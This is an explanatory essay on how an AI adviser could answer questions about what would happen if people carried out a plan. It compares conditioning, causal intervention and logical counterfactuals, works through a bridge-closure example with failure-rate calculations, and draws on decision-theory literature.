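# Third-person counterfactuals: how an AI could answer "what if humans implemented this plan?"

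## The question, and who is asking about whom

A third-person counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if somebody else acted in a certain way. Historians make such statements about what would have followed if a general had retreated, and consultants make them about what a price rise would do to a firm's sales. The subject has drawn attention in artificial intelligence because people can show a capable AI a plan and ask what would happen if they carried it out. To answer, the AI has to describe a world in which people do something they have not done and may never do. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have developed several methods for constructing such a world, and for some plans these methods lead to opposite advice.

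A city council is considering closing an old road bridge for repairs. Before voting, it asks an AI what would happen if it closed the bridge. The council is the asker and the AI is the adviser. The actor is whoever would take the supposed action, which here is also the council. The asker and the actor can be different. For example, a shopkeeper near the bridge could ask the AI the same question about the council. The actor is also sometimes a computer program.

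The question leaves out why the council closes the bridge. An engineer may have found cracks in the piers and alarmed the council, or the piers may be sound and the council may be acting because a repair grant runs out in the spring. The council's words fit either explanation. An adviser that assumes the cracks will predict a long and expensive repair, while one that assumes the grant will predict some months of bad traffic and then a better bridge.

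It also leaves open what else would be different, such as whether the bus company would reroute its buses, or whether the money would come from the road budget or the schools budget. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1947 with the example of a match that nobody strikes. It seems true that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only if there was oxygen in the room, the match was dry, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. We can't change only the strike and keep every other fact the same, because one of those facts is that the match never lit.

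It also matters whether the council has read the answer. If the adviser predicts that a closure in March would jam the other crossing for weeks, the council may close the bridge in August instead, and the prediction then describes a closure that nobody carries out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an extreme case in which someone tries to map the final route of a road still under construction, while the builders can see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Councils rarely try to prove a prediction wrong, but they do react to advice.

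### First person and third person

The terms "first-person counterfactual" and "third-person counterfactual" come from Benya (also spelled Benja) Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI. In the post *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein calls a counterfactual first-person if you consider the world where you do X while deciding whether to do X. It is third-person if you consider the world where another agent does X while deciding whether that agent should have done X instead of Y.

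Fallenstein needed both for a technical reason. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of decision theories that choose the output of an agent's algorithm by considering what follows wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. A UDT agent works out what would follow from each of its own possible outputs, so its counterfactuals are first-person. A mathematician who wants to prove that the agent chooses well has to ask from the outside whether it should have chosen something else, which requires a third-person counterfactual.

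The bridge case stretches the definition a little, because the council has not yet made a decision to second-guess. But philosophers also use the word "counterfactual" for statements whose "if" part, the antecedent, may well turn out to be true. For example, someone can argue that a man has taken arsenic by pointing out that, if he had, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now. So "if the council closed the bridge" still counts as a counterfactual even if the council later closes it.

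The person reasoning also changes partway through the exchange. The adviser considers the closure in the third person. The council then uses the adviser's answer to deliberate about the closure in the first person, and may not notice that the adviser supposed something different from what the council is now deciding about.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Fallenstein's, thought the two kinds were nearly one problem. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares proposes that instead of asking which decision theory an agent should run, one can look for a procedure that takes a description of a world and an agent in it, and identifies the best action open to that agent, whatever its algorithm. With such a procedure, one could build an agent that applies it to itself as well as it can. Fallenstein calls the relation a sort of duality and also describes the reverse direction. Given a good way for an agent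 to weigh its own options, one can try to use it from outside to judge somebody else's. For instance, an adviser might reason through the closure as the council would.

"Try to" matters here, because a method can work in one direction and fail in the other. Soares describes a method based on logical proof that finds the best strategy for an agent that is itself running the method. Soares then applies it to a trivial program that has three options, Hi, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. The method recommends Hi or Med, depending only on which it considers first.

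Jessica Taylor gives a more general reason to expect trouble in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. Taylor examines the view that there is no fact about what would have happened, only an agent's uncertainty, when it acts, about what it will do. On that view, one agent can be unsure about an action that another can predict. The councillors may not know on Tuesday how they will vote on Wednesday, while an adviser that has studied their past votes is almost certain. Because the two know different things, they will evaluate the same action differently. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another's action is good, which Taylor considers a main defect of the view. Soares's conversion looks safest when the adviser and the actor have similar knowledge of the actor, but an AI adviser may well know more.

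Chris Leong makes a closely related distinction between external and reflective problems in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. In an external problem, an observer outside the situation asks which decision would bring the most utility, a numerical score for how good an outcome is. In a reflective problem, an agent with full knowledge of its own source code asks which decision would bring the most utility for the kind of agent it is. If the agent knows that it always maximises utility, and no two options tie, that knowledge already determines what it will do, which leaves little to ask.

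### Why the alternative has to be constructed

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic decision procedure, one that always gives the same output for the same input, in a deterministic environment. The procedure will take exactly one action. A complete description of that world contains this action and its consequences, but nothing about the alternatives.

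Suppose the council is in such a world and will in fact leave the bridge open. A perfect description of that world includes no closure, so an adviser who has the description must alter it to say what a closure would do. The adviser could change the engineer's report, the councillors' opinions, the show of hands, or only the barriers across the road, and each change gives a different world. The adviser can't work out which change to make just by learning more about the actual world, because the bridge stays open there.

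The debate about free will raises a related problem. If the past and the laws of physics fix every action, it is hard to see how anybody could have done otherwise. Some philosophers conclude that determinism and free choice cannot both be real, and others look for an understanding of choice that fits a deterministic world. The adviser does not need to settle this dispute, because somebody has to specify what the world with the closed bridge is like whether or not the councillors are free.

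Demski and Garrabrant explain why the problem is easy to miss by comparing a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. For the player, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so "what if I pressed the other button?" has a definite answer. The agent inside the world has no such function, because its action is one more fact about that world. People who look at a decision problem from outside feel like the player, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that these people have already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a gap where the agent's action goes, which is most of what solving the problem requires. An adviser is partly in both positions, since it can view the council from outside but shares a world with the council, which will respond to its answer among other things.

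### Ambiguous, unlikely and impossible antecedents

Three different things can go wrong with a supposition about an actor, and they call for different remedies.

The question may be ambiguous. In the standard example, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, Julius Caesar is in command during the Korean War, and we ask whether he would have used the atom bomb or catapults. The bomb sounds right in a conversation about Caesar's brutality, and catapults sound right in one about his choice of weapons. Learning more about Caesar would not help, because the answer depends on what the speaker meant to keep the same. The adviser can find that out by asking the council which story about the closure it has in mind.

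If the antecedent is clear but very unlikely, the few worlds in which it comes true tend to be odd. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost always takes a poor action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action can therefore look like the worse choice because of what would have caused it, not because of its effects. Likewise, if the council has refused for twenty years to close the bridge, the worlds in which it closes the bridge next month may mostly be worlds in which part of the bridge has fallen into the river.

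Finally, the antecedent may be logically impossible. Taylor imagines a robot that takes action X, later runs its own source code on the same observations, and finds that the code returns X. The robot still wants to say that it could have done Y. But a program's output for a given input is fixed, like the result of a sum. A world where the same code returns Y is therefore incoherent, and reasoning about it for long enough leads to a contradiction. Soares's program that always picks Low is the simplest example.

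Standard philosophical theory is of little use here. It counts a counterfactual as true when its consequence holds in all the closest worlds where the antecedent holds. If there are no such worlds, the counterfactual is trivially true, as *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* sets out. It would then be true that the program would have earned 3 had it picked Hi, and also true that it would have earned nothing. Timothy Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles* and attributes the strong impression that some of these statements are false to a fallible rule of thumb. He may be right about what the statements mean, but an adviser still could not use them, because every action the actor provably will not take would count as both excellent and disastrous.

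One option is to suppose a different actor. Fallenstein distinguishes physical counterfactuals, which are about how another agent would have done in the same place, from logical counterfactuals, which are about what would have followed if this same agent had acted differently. The physical kind involves no contradiction, and Fallenstein chose it for a proof about UDT because it was easier to reason about, but suspected that people really care about the logical kind. For the bridge, using the physical kind would mean imagining a council with other members who favour closure, which doesn't answer the present councillors' question about themselves.

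When the actors are human, ambiguity arises in nearly every question about a plan. Improbability arises too, since people and institutions have settled habits. Strict impossibility mostly does not, because the adviser would have to know enough about the councillors to prove how they will vote, and nobody has a description of a human being that would support such a proof. Strict impossibility becomes a practical problem if the council hands the decision to traffic-control software and the adviser can read the code.

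This helps only to a limited extent. Demski and Garrabrant note that some uncertainty about an action can make the supposition well defined without making the resulting predictions reasonable, as in the cosmic-ray case. As an adviser gets better at predicting people, it assigns very low probability to more of their untried options, and the worlds in which people take those options become stranger. An exact description of the actor doesn't remove ambiguity either. A comment under *A different angle on UDT* considers a variant in which the program that picks Low appears under two names. Changing what the first name stands for makes the payoff for Hi undefined, changing the second makes it 3, and changing both makes it 1. The commenter doubts that any of these answers is objectively correct.

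Accounts of how to build the imagined world differ in what they allow to change. The choice matters because, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a very capable system with a faulty method could act badly in a systematic way even if its goals were good. Conditioning treats the closure as news and updates every belief on it, including beliefs about cracks in the piers. Intervention sets the closure from outside and leaves its usual causes as they were. On the closest-worlds account, the adviser considers the worlds with a closed bridge that are most like the actual world, and the asker's purpose helps decide what counts as likeness. Logical counterfactuals, devised for actors that are programs, suppose that the same algorithm gives a different output and carry that change to everything that depends on the algorithm.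 Proof-based definitions replace the imagined world with a deduction, so that an action leads to an outcome if the adviser can prove that the action implies the outcome, subject to some safeguards. Leong would have the adviser set aside enough of what it knows about the actor that the rest is again consistent with more than one action.

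## Treating the plan as news

The simplest way to picture the closed bridge is to condition on the closure, which means treating it as news. Soares and Fallenstein count this among the earliest methods decision theorists proposed for working out what would happen if an agent took some action. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news.

Formally, the adviser's answer is a conditional probability:

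P(outcome | plan) = P(outcome and plan) / P(plan)

In words, it is the proportion of cases with the outcome among all the cases in which people carry out the plan.

Treating the plan as news works well for many questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they pass or fail, and so decides not to study. Conditional probabilities correct this mistake, because passing is more likely given that the student studies. But they also reflect correlations that aren't causal. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

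### The bridge, worked in full

Suppose that 20% of bridges are weak and the rest are sound. Councils usually know something about the state of their bridges, so they close and repair 90% of the weak ones and 5% of the sound ones. After closure and repair, a weak bridge has a 10% chance of failing over the following ten years and a sound one has a 1% chance. Without closure and repair, the chances are 40% and 2%.

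Out of 1,000 bridges, 200 are weak, and councils close 180 of these. Councils also close 40 of the 800 sound bridges. The expected number of failures in each group is the group's size times its failure rate.

| | Weak bridges | Sound bridges | Total | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed and repaired | 180 | 40 | 220 | 18 + 0.4 = 18.4 |
| Left open | 20 | 760 | 780 | 8 + 15.2 = 23.2 |

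Conditioning compares the two rows:

P(failure | closed) = 18.4 / 220 = 8.4%

P(failure | open) = 23.2 / 780 = 3.0%

On these figures the council should leave the bridge open.

Now suppose that somebody sets the action from outside, without regard to the state of the bridge. The 20% chance that the bridge is weak then stays at 20% whichever action we consider:

P(failure | do(close)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.0% + 0.8% = 2.8%

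P(failure | do(leave open)) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 8.0% + 1.6% = 9.6%

On these figures, the council should close it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed this kind of calculation for decisions in general. The decision-maker lists the facts that the action can't influence, works out how the action would do under each, and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of those facts before anyone acts.

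Both calculations use the same four failure rates and differ only in how much weight they give weak bridges. About 82% of the closed bridges are weak, but less than 3% of the open ones are, so conditioning compares repairing a mostly weak group with leaving a mostly sound group alone. This makes closure look nearly three times as dangerous as doing nothing, even though it lowers the risk for both weak and sound bridges.

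The council is choosing what to do with one bridge, whose piers are already either sound or unsound. Leaving it open would be good news about the piers but would not strengthen them. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing an option because it would be good news "an irrational policy of managing the news", a phrase that Soares and Fallenstein quote.

The standard philosophical example is the Smoking Lesion. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* presents a version in which smoking does not cause cancer, but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and smoking. Conditioning counts against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion, even though quitting would not protect anyone from cancer in this imaginary world.

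Real medical records have a similar structure. *Computer-Aided Drug Design for Immunosuppressive Tumor Microenvironment Reprogramming*, a 2026 review, lists what shapes the treatments in such records: disease severity, the clinician's judgment, earlier therapies, and the institution's habits. A model can learn these patterns and predict outcomes accurately without estimating what a different treatment would have done.

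### Plans that have no chance of happening

If the adviser is certain that the council will not close the bridge, P(closed) is zero. The probability that the council closes the bridge and the bridge fails is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant derive this result for an agent that knows its own behaviour and tries to evaluate an action it won't take. An adviser that estimates probabilities by counting past cases also gets 0/0 for a new plan, even without being certain that humans won't carry it out, because nobody has done so before.

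The philosopher Alan Hájek objects to the ratio formula, arguing that a conditional probability can have a clear value even when its condition has probability zero. Some theorists therefore treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An adviser that does this can assign a value to "failure, given closure" even when it is certain that there will be no closure. In that case the ratio formula doesn't constrain the value, so the adviser needs some other reason to say 3% rather than 90%.

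Another repair is to give every option at least a small probability, which Soares and Fallenstein consider partial and unsatisfying. The formula's result then depends on how the adviser explains the small chance that an unlikely option is chosen.

### Unlikely plans and their likeliest causes

Soares gives dollar amounts for the cosmic-ray case in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking its brain and making it do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it needs a $1,000 hospital check. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck it.

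An agent that conditions on its action reasons that if it takes the $100, a ray must have struck it and it will end up $900 worse off, so it takes the $1. Whether the chance of a strike is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, the probability of a strike given that the agent takes the $100 is exactly 1, because only a strike can make it take the $100.

Suppose the agent might also take the $100 for the ordinary reason that it is more than $1, and that this too is very unlikely. If r is the share of the $100 cases that involve a ray, taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000r dollars on average. That is more than $1 only if r is below 9.9%, so the ordinary reason has to be more than about 9.1 times as likely as the ray. The advice then depends on the ratio of two very small probabilities, and an adviser will rarely have good evidence about either.

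The agent's belief about itself is also correct, because reasoning this way leads it to take the $100 only when a ray strikes. Soares points out that an agent that looks only at the effects of its action would take the $100, which would make the statement about its habits false. Someone can steer an agent that conditions on its action into a bad choice by telling it suitable facts about itself.

This can happen with human plans too, without any cosmic rays. Suppose someone asks an adviser what would happen if their town banned private cars from next Monday. Towns hardly ever do this at a week's notice. Of every ten that did, perhaps seven would be dealing with an emergency such as a fuel shortage or a chemical leak, two would have banned cars after someone deceived the public about the plan, and one would have considered the ban calmly and liked it. An adviser that conditions on the ban puts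 90% of its weight on the first nine towns. It predicts empty shops and furious residents, mostly because of the fuel shortage and the deception. The asker had the tenth town in mind, so they learn very little about banning cars.

The error can also make a plan look better than it is. If only towns with a large surplus make their buses free, an adviser that hears of free buses in a poor town may infer that the town has come into money, and predict healthy finances. In both directions, the distortion tends to be largest for plans that people rarely adopt, which are also the plans they have the least experience with and most need advice about.

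### Conditioning on the actor's reasons as well

The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, defended conditioning against examples of this kind. Eells agreed with the critics about which actions were right, but argued that conditional probabilities recommend the same actions once the agent accounts for what it knows about itself. If some hidden factor affects both a rational person's choice and the outcome, it must affect the choice through that person's beliefs and desires. The person can observe these, and once they have, the choice carries no further information about the hidden factor.

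Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why this argument is called the "tickle defence". If you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the hidden factor is present, you can already tell from the tickle or its absence whether the factor is there, so you learn nothing more about it from your decision.

An outside adviser can try the same thing with the council's reasons. Suppose the adviser has learned from the engineers' accurate report whether the bridge is weak. If it is weak, the chance of failure is 10% with closure and 40% without. If it is sound, the chances are 1% and 2%. Closure is better either way, so the reversal disappears, and conditioning and intervention give the same figures.

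The report doesn't even have to be correct, as long as the councillors learn about the state of the piers only from it. Then P(weak | report, closed) = P(weak | report), so the closure adds no evidence about the piers beyond what the report already contains. The adviser may still be wrong about the piers, but not because it took the vote as evidence.

The result changes if the adviser knows only part of what the council knows. Suppose the adviser has seen an old inspection record that marks 80% of weak bridges and 10% of sound ones as doubtful, while the councillors have fresher information and close bridges at the same rates as before. This bridge has a clean record. Among the original 1,000 bridges, 40 weak ones and 720 sound ones have clean records. Councils close 36 of the weak ones (90%) and 36 of the sound ones (5%), so half of the closed bridges with clean records are weak. Conditioning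 on the record and the action gives a 5.5% chance of failure with closure and 2.2% without, while setting the action from outside gives 1.5% and 4.0%. The record improves the adviser's beliefs about the bridge, but conditioning still favours leaving it open when closing it would reduce the risk. Conditioning also favours leaving the bridge open if the record marks it as doubtful, with an 8.6% chance of failure if it stays open and 9.8% if it is closed.

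An adviser is often in this position. Councillors hear things from maintenance crews that nobody writes down, and they may keep their real reasons private. Sometimes the reasons do not exist yet. If the council asks in January about closing the bridge in June, and the engineers will report in March, supposing the closure amounts to supposing a bad report. This inference can also mislead the council. If the councillors already know that the piers are sound and want to close the bridge only to use the repair grant, the adviser's 8.4% includes an inference they know to be false, and the right figure for them is 1%.

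Complete knowledge of the reasons may not be enough, because people do not always do what they decide. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that Eells's argument assumes slips between choice and action do not themselves favour one side of the correlation. Suppose the council votes to leave the bridge open, but a foreman then sees a crack widening and puts up the barriers anyway. The closure is evidence of weakness again, however well the adviser understood the vote. The cosmic ray is the same kind of slip, since it doesn't work through the agent's reasons.

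In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober say the defence rests on assumptions about rational deliberation, not causality. Their answer to lopsided slips, which Armendt quotes, is that the more an agent's actions escape its deliberation, the less sense it makes to apply standards of rational choice to it. Armendt doubts that this comes in degrees, and notes that slips can be lopsided while the agent still has a real choice. Armendt seems right, and the reply helps an adviser even less, because a council whose decisions sometimes go astray still needs to know whether to close the bridge.

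The defence also fails when the reasons completely determine the action. If councils always closed bridges that their engineers called weak, conditioning on such a report and an open bridge would give 0/0, which is undefined. The defence works best when the reasons account for the correlation but leave some uncertainty about the action.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants that careful deliberation removes the correlation but still objects to the defence. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, a filmgoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, and sensibly plans to stay seated. The filmgoer also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal if and only if there is popcorn, and that nothing else would make them get up. Going would therefore be excellent evidence of popcorn, so an agent that conditions on its choice leans towards going. It takes this inclination as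 a sign of popcorn and leans further, until it is convinced that there is popcorn whether it goes or not. The correlation has then gone, but the agent still goes to buy popcorn that has sold out.

Sobel explains that Eells's argument requires one action to be better in every state of the world. Closing the bridge meets that condition if failure is all that matters. If the cost of repairs matters too, closing a sound bridge may be a waste, so the council has to judge correctly how likely the bridge is to be weak. A council that thinks "we are inclined to close it, and most bridges that councils close are weak, so ours probably is" could talk itself into an expensive repair without any new evidence about the piers.

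Soares and Fallenstein offer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help because the link to the action is built into the situation. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal and sends a message asking for $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message. Given the message, paying implies no scandal and refusing implies one, so an AI that conditions on its action pays $100 million to avoid the news of a $150 million loss.

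Paying does not affect the scandal. An AI that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses about $100 million on average. An AI that would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average.

Huttegger's conclusion about the defence is moderate. Skyrms had shown that a deliberating agent can get stuck in indecision while its actions are still correlated with the hidden factor. Huttegger models agents that keep examining their own attitudes until no correlation is left, and these agents end up agreeing with causal reasoning. The exceptions arise when an agent expects not to be fully effective in its choices. But this all happens within the actor's own deliberation, so an outside adviser can use it only if the actor reports its reasons fully and truthfully.

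### When the asker wants a forecast

Some people who ask about the closure have no say in it. An insurer who reads in the newspaper that the council has closed the bridge wants to know how likely the bridge is to fail. The right answer is 8.4%, because the closure is evidence that the piers are weak. An insurer who used 2.8% would set the premium at about a third of what it should be. The shopkeeper deciding whether to renew a lease, knowing the council might close the bridge, is in a similar position, and so is anyone betting in a conditional prediction market, where bets are void unless the plan goes ahead.

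Medical researchers disagree about how much such forecasts are worth. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to colleagues who had suggested that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. They call this overstated, because a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate a patient's risk from known characteristics, whether or not those characteristics cause the outcome. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, sensibly states that such models can help doctors plan care and decide whom to monitor, but that a high predicted risk doesn't show that a particular therapy would help.

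The distinction matters for AI advisers because of how developers train them. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), language models learn from data about the world as it is, so they pick up only the factual part of what causal reasoning requires. A forum post, *Is EDT correct*, adds that telling a predictor trained on past behaviour that the agent took a certain action also gives it information. Unless its training or instructions correct for this, an adviser asked what would happen if the council closed the bridge may treat the closure as news and give the answer that suits the insurer.

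Forecasts can also go wrong. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that if a model is wrong about how often things occur together, its conclusions about interventions aren't guaranteed to be right, even if its causal knowledge is correct. Knowing those frequencies is also not enough to determine what an intervention would do. In the bridge example, 8.4% of closed bridges and 3.0% of open ones failed. This could be because councils close weak bridges, even though repairs help. But the figures would fit equally well if all bridges started out alike and clumsy repairs damaged them, in which case the council should leave its bridge open. To tell which explanation is right, the adviser has to know why councils close bridges and what the repairs do.

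## Treating the plan as an outside intervention

One way to write down why councils close bridges and what the repairs do is a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from its direct causes. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the standard definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the bridge, let W be whether the piers are weak, C whether the council closes and repairs the bridge, and F whether it fails within ten years:

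W := U₁

C := f(W, U₂)

F := g(W, C, U₃)

The U's are background facts whose causes are outside the model. U₁ might be the quality of the original concrete, U₂ the state of the council's budget, and U₃ the floods and heavy lorries of the next ten years. Given probabilities for the U's, the equations give probabilities for all the other variables.

Pearl's do-operator turns a supposition into a change to this model. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the adviser finds the node that stands for the action, cuts its connections to its causes, sets its value, and works out what changes downstream. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) explain in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that this means replacing one line of the equations with a constant. Here the second line becomes C := closed and the other two stay the same, which gives the 2.8% chance of failure already worked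 out for a closure set from outside.

The replacement can also be a new rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker who goes to university if and only if a lottery selects them. The council's plan might be to close the bridge if and only if the engineers find it weak. If the engineers always judge correctly, the chance of failure is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and the bridge has an 80% chance of staying open.

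Intervention gives an answer even when the plan has no chance of happening, because g has a value for a closed bridge even if no council ever closes one. It also avoids the cosmic ray problem, since setting the agent's action does not make a ray any more likely.

Somebody still has to know g. Déletang and colleagues studied game-playing AI agents in a simulator, where they could make a change that the system would never produce on its own, such as a tile of lava appearing next to the agent. Their existing runs didn't show what would happen after such a change, so they had to generate new runs from that point. An adviser can't rerun a city, so must get g from what engineers know about repairs.

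The same experiments show that an accurate forecast can fail to predict the effect of a change. One agent had learned to find a reward at the left or right end of a maze in which the type of floor always matched the reward's position. It went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, this fell to 53.6%, because the agent had been following the floor. A second agent, trained on all combinations of floor and reward position, stayed at 99.6%.

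### A closure that did not happen

Suppose the council has voted to leave the bridge open, and a councillor asks what would have happened if the council had closed it. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

In the abduction step, the adviser uses what actually happened to update its beliefs about the background facts. Of the 780 bridges that councils leave open, 20 are weak, so this bridge has a 2.6% chance of being weak. In the action step, the adviser replaces the council's equation with C := closed. In the prediction step, it runs the altered model with the updated beliefs. If councils had closed and repaired all 780 bridges, 2 of the weak ones and 7.6 of the sound ones would have failed, which is 1.2%, compared with the 3.0% that fail when left open.

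In this procedure, the council's real vote counts as evidence about the piers, but the imagined vote does not. If the council has not voted yet, the adviser can still use an inspection record in the abduction step. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure becomes ordinary conditioning without the action step and a plain intervention without the abduction step. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) applies the same procedure to the actions of AI agents.

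Now suppose the bridge stayed open and collapsed, and an inquiry asks whether closing it would have prevented the collapse. Of the 23.2 expected failures among open bridges, 8 are weak bridges and 15.2 are sound ones. The adviser can no longer answer from the failure rates alone, because he or she also has to know whether the cause of the collapse would have brought down a repaired bridge.

If every bridge that fails after repair would also have failed without it, then a quarter of the weak bridges that collapsed (10% out of 40%) and half of the sound ones (1% out of 2%) would have collapsed even if repaired. That is 9.6 out of 23.2, or 41%. If the dangers to a repaired bridge are instead unrelated to the dangers to an unrepaired one, the usual failure rates for repaired bridges (10% and 1%) apply, and the answer is 4%. Both models fit all the failure rates, and even a trial that closed bridges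 at random could not distinguish them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that answers to such questions depend strongly on how the model treats its background variables. Advice about a plan that has not yet been decided on mostly avoids this difficulty, because there is no observed outcome to account for.

### Which node is the plan?

The model has one variable for the closure, but an actual closure is thousands of acts over a year or more. Councillors vote, a clerk signs the order, a contractor hires a crew, and drivers find other routes. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same problem for a single machine. An accurate description of an AI contains transistors but no separate "action", and it is hard to draw a boundary around the action if the AI runs on several computers. A model that treats the AI's choice as a single node may also miss side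 effects, such as the machine overheating because some choices take so much computation.

Statisticians meet the same difficulty with variables such as years of schooling or national income, which combine many smaller quantities. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, show that setting such a total has no definite effect until somebody specifies how its components change. In their linear model, the effect of raising the total by one unit is

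β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ

where β is the effect of each component on the outcome and d is how much that component changes.

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) points out that a strict speed limit can reduce traffic on one road by pushing drivers onto others, while better public transport would not have that effect. Suppose a council wants 1,000 fewer cars a day on an old bridge. With a speed limit, if 90% of the drivers who leave the old bridge switch to the next one, the next bridge gets 900 more cars a day. With a new bus service, if only 5% switch, the next bridge gets 50 more. If each measure removes half of the 1,000 cars, the next bridge gets 475 more. All three figures are correct answers to "what if traffic on the old bridge fell by 1,000 cars a day?"

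The adviser might fill the gap by assuming whatever mixture usually produces such a fall. Tsao and colleagues warn against an extreme version of this, where someone "sets" the total by waiting for the world to produce it. That brings back the causes that normally produce the total, along with their other effects. For a town that bans cars at a week's notice, the usual cause is an emergency, so the adviser would again be predicting the results of a fuel shortage.

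Sometimes it is impossible to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of a person's day, in which work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24 hours. An extra hour of work replaces an hour of another activity, so nobody can measure its effect on health separately from the effect of losing that hour. Similarly, a council with a fixed budget can't spend more on repairs without spending less elsewhere, so the adviser has to know what the council would cut.

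Medical researchers have argued for years about whether these problems make some questions meaningless. A 2015 post on Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, discusses M. A. Hernán and S. L. Taubman's view that studies of obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions on body mass they compare. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) makes the point for economists that policy makers need to know what an actual policy would do, not what would happen if obese people suddenly became like non-obese people. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) recommends that modellers state how they intend to carry out an intervention, for instance which diets they would use to change total cholesterol.

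Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, replies that the effect of setting a variable is useful even if nobody can set it directly. The effect gives a theoretical limit on what future interventions could achieve, constrains the effects of interventions people can already carry out, and can serve as an intermediate step in calculating those effects. This seems right for the bridge. The adviser can first work out what a finished repair does to the piers, then add the effects of how the council brings the repair about. But the council needs to know those added effects too, and can't get them from do(closed) alone.

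### A vote, a decree and a change of mind

Experiments confirm that a measure's effects can depend on who brings it about. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) found that a policy increased cooperation more when participants had chosen it democratically than when it was imposed on them. The design accounted for the possibility that people who vote for a policy are the ones it works best on. But the effect may not be general. A follow-up, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed it in the original data with a new method but did not find it in an experiment where participants did real work and their pay did not depend on other people's effort.

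The body that carries out the plan can matter even more. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of fixed-term contracts for extra teachers. Pupils' test scores rose significantly when an international charity offered the contracts, but did not change when the Kenyan government offered identical ones. According to the research network J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, political resistance and weak bureaucratic capacity undermined the government's version. An adviser that had learned the effect of do(contract) from the charity's schools would have given the Kenyan government the wrong forecast.

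Cutting the arrows into an action also removes the actor's reasons for it. Suppose the councillors think the bridge is sound and the repair a waste of money. After do(closed) they still think so, but they close it anyway. This may do no harm for a single act, but for a long plan the adviser has to decide whether the councillors' opinions start to affect what they do again the next day.

Suppose the repair needs twelve monthly votes, and the council permanently abandons it if any vote fails. Each month, a council that sees no point in the repair has an 80% chance of voting to continue, while a convinced council has a 99% chance. An unfinished repair does not help the bridge, so the bridge's chance of failure is 2.8% if the repair is finished and 9.6% if it is not.

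| What the adviser sets | Chance the repair is finished | Chance the bridge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first vote only | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| All twelve votes | 100% | 2.8% |
| The councillors' belief that the repair is needed | 89% | 3.6% |

If the adviser sets only the first vote, the plan has a 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%, chance of surviving the other eleven. The adviser then predicts that the council will soon abandon the plan, which may be true but doesn't answer someone who asked what the plan would do if people implemented it. Setting all twelve votes makes the plan look best, but the adviser is then describing a year in which councillors keep voting for something they consider absurd and nobody resigns or stops turning up.

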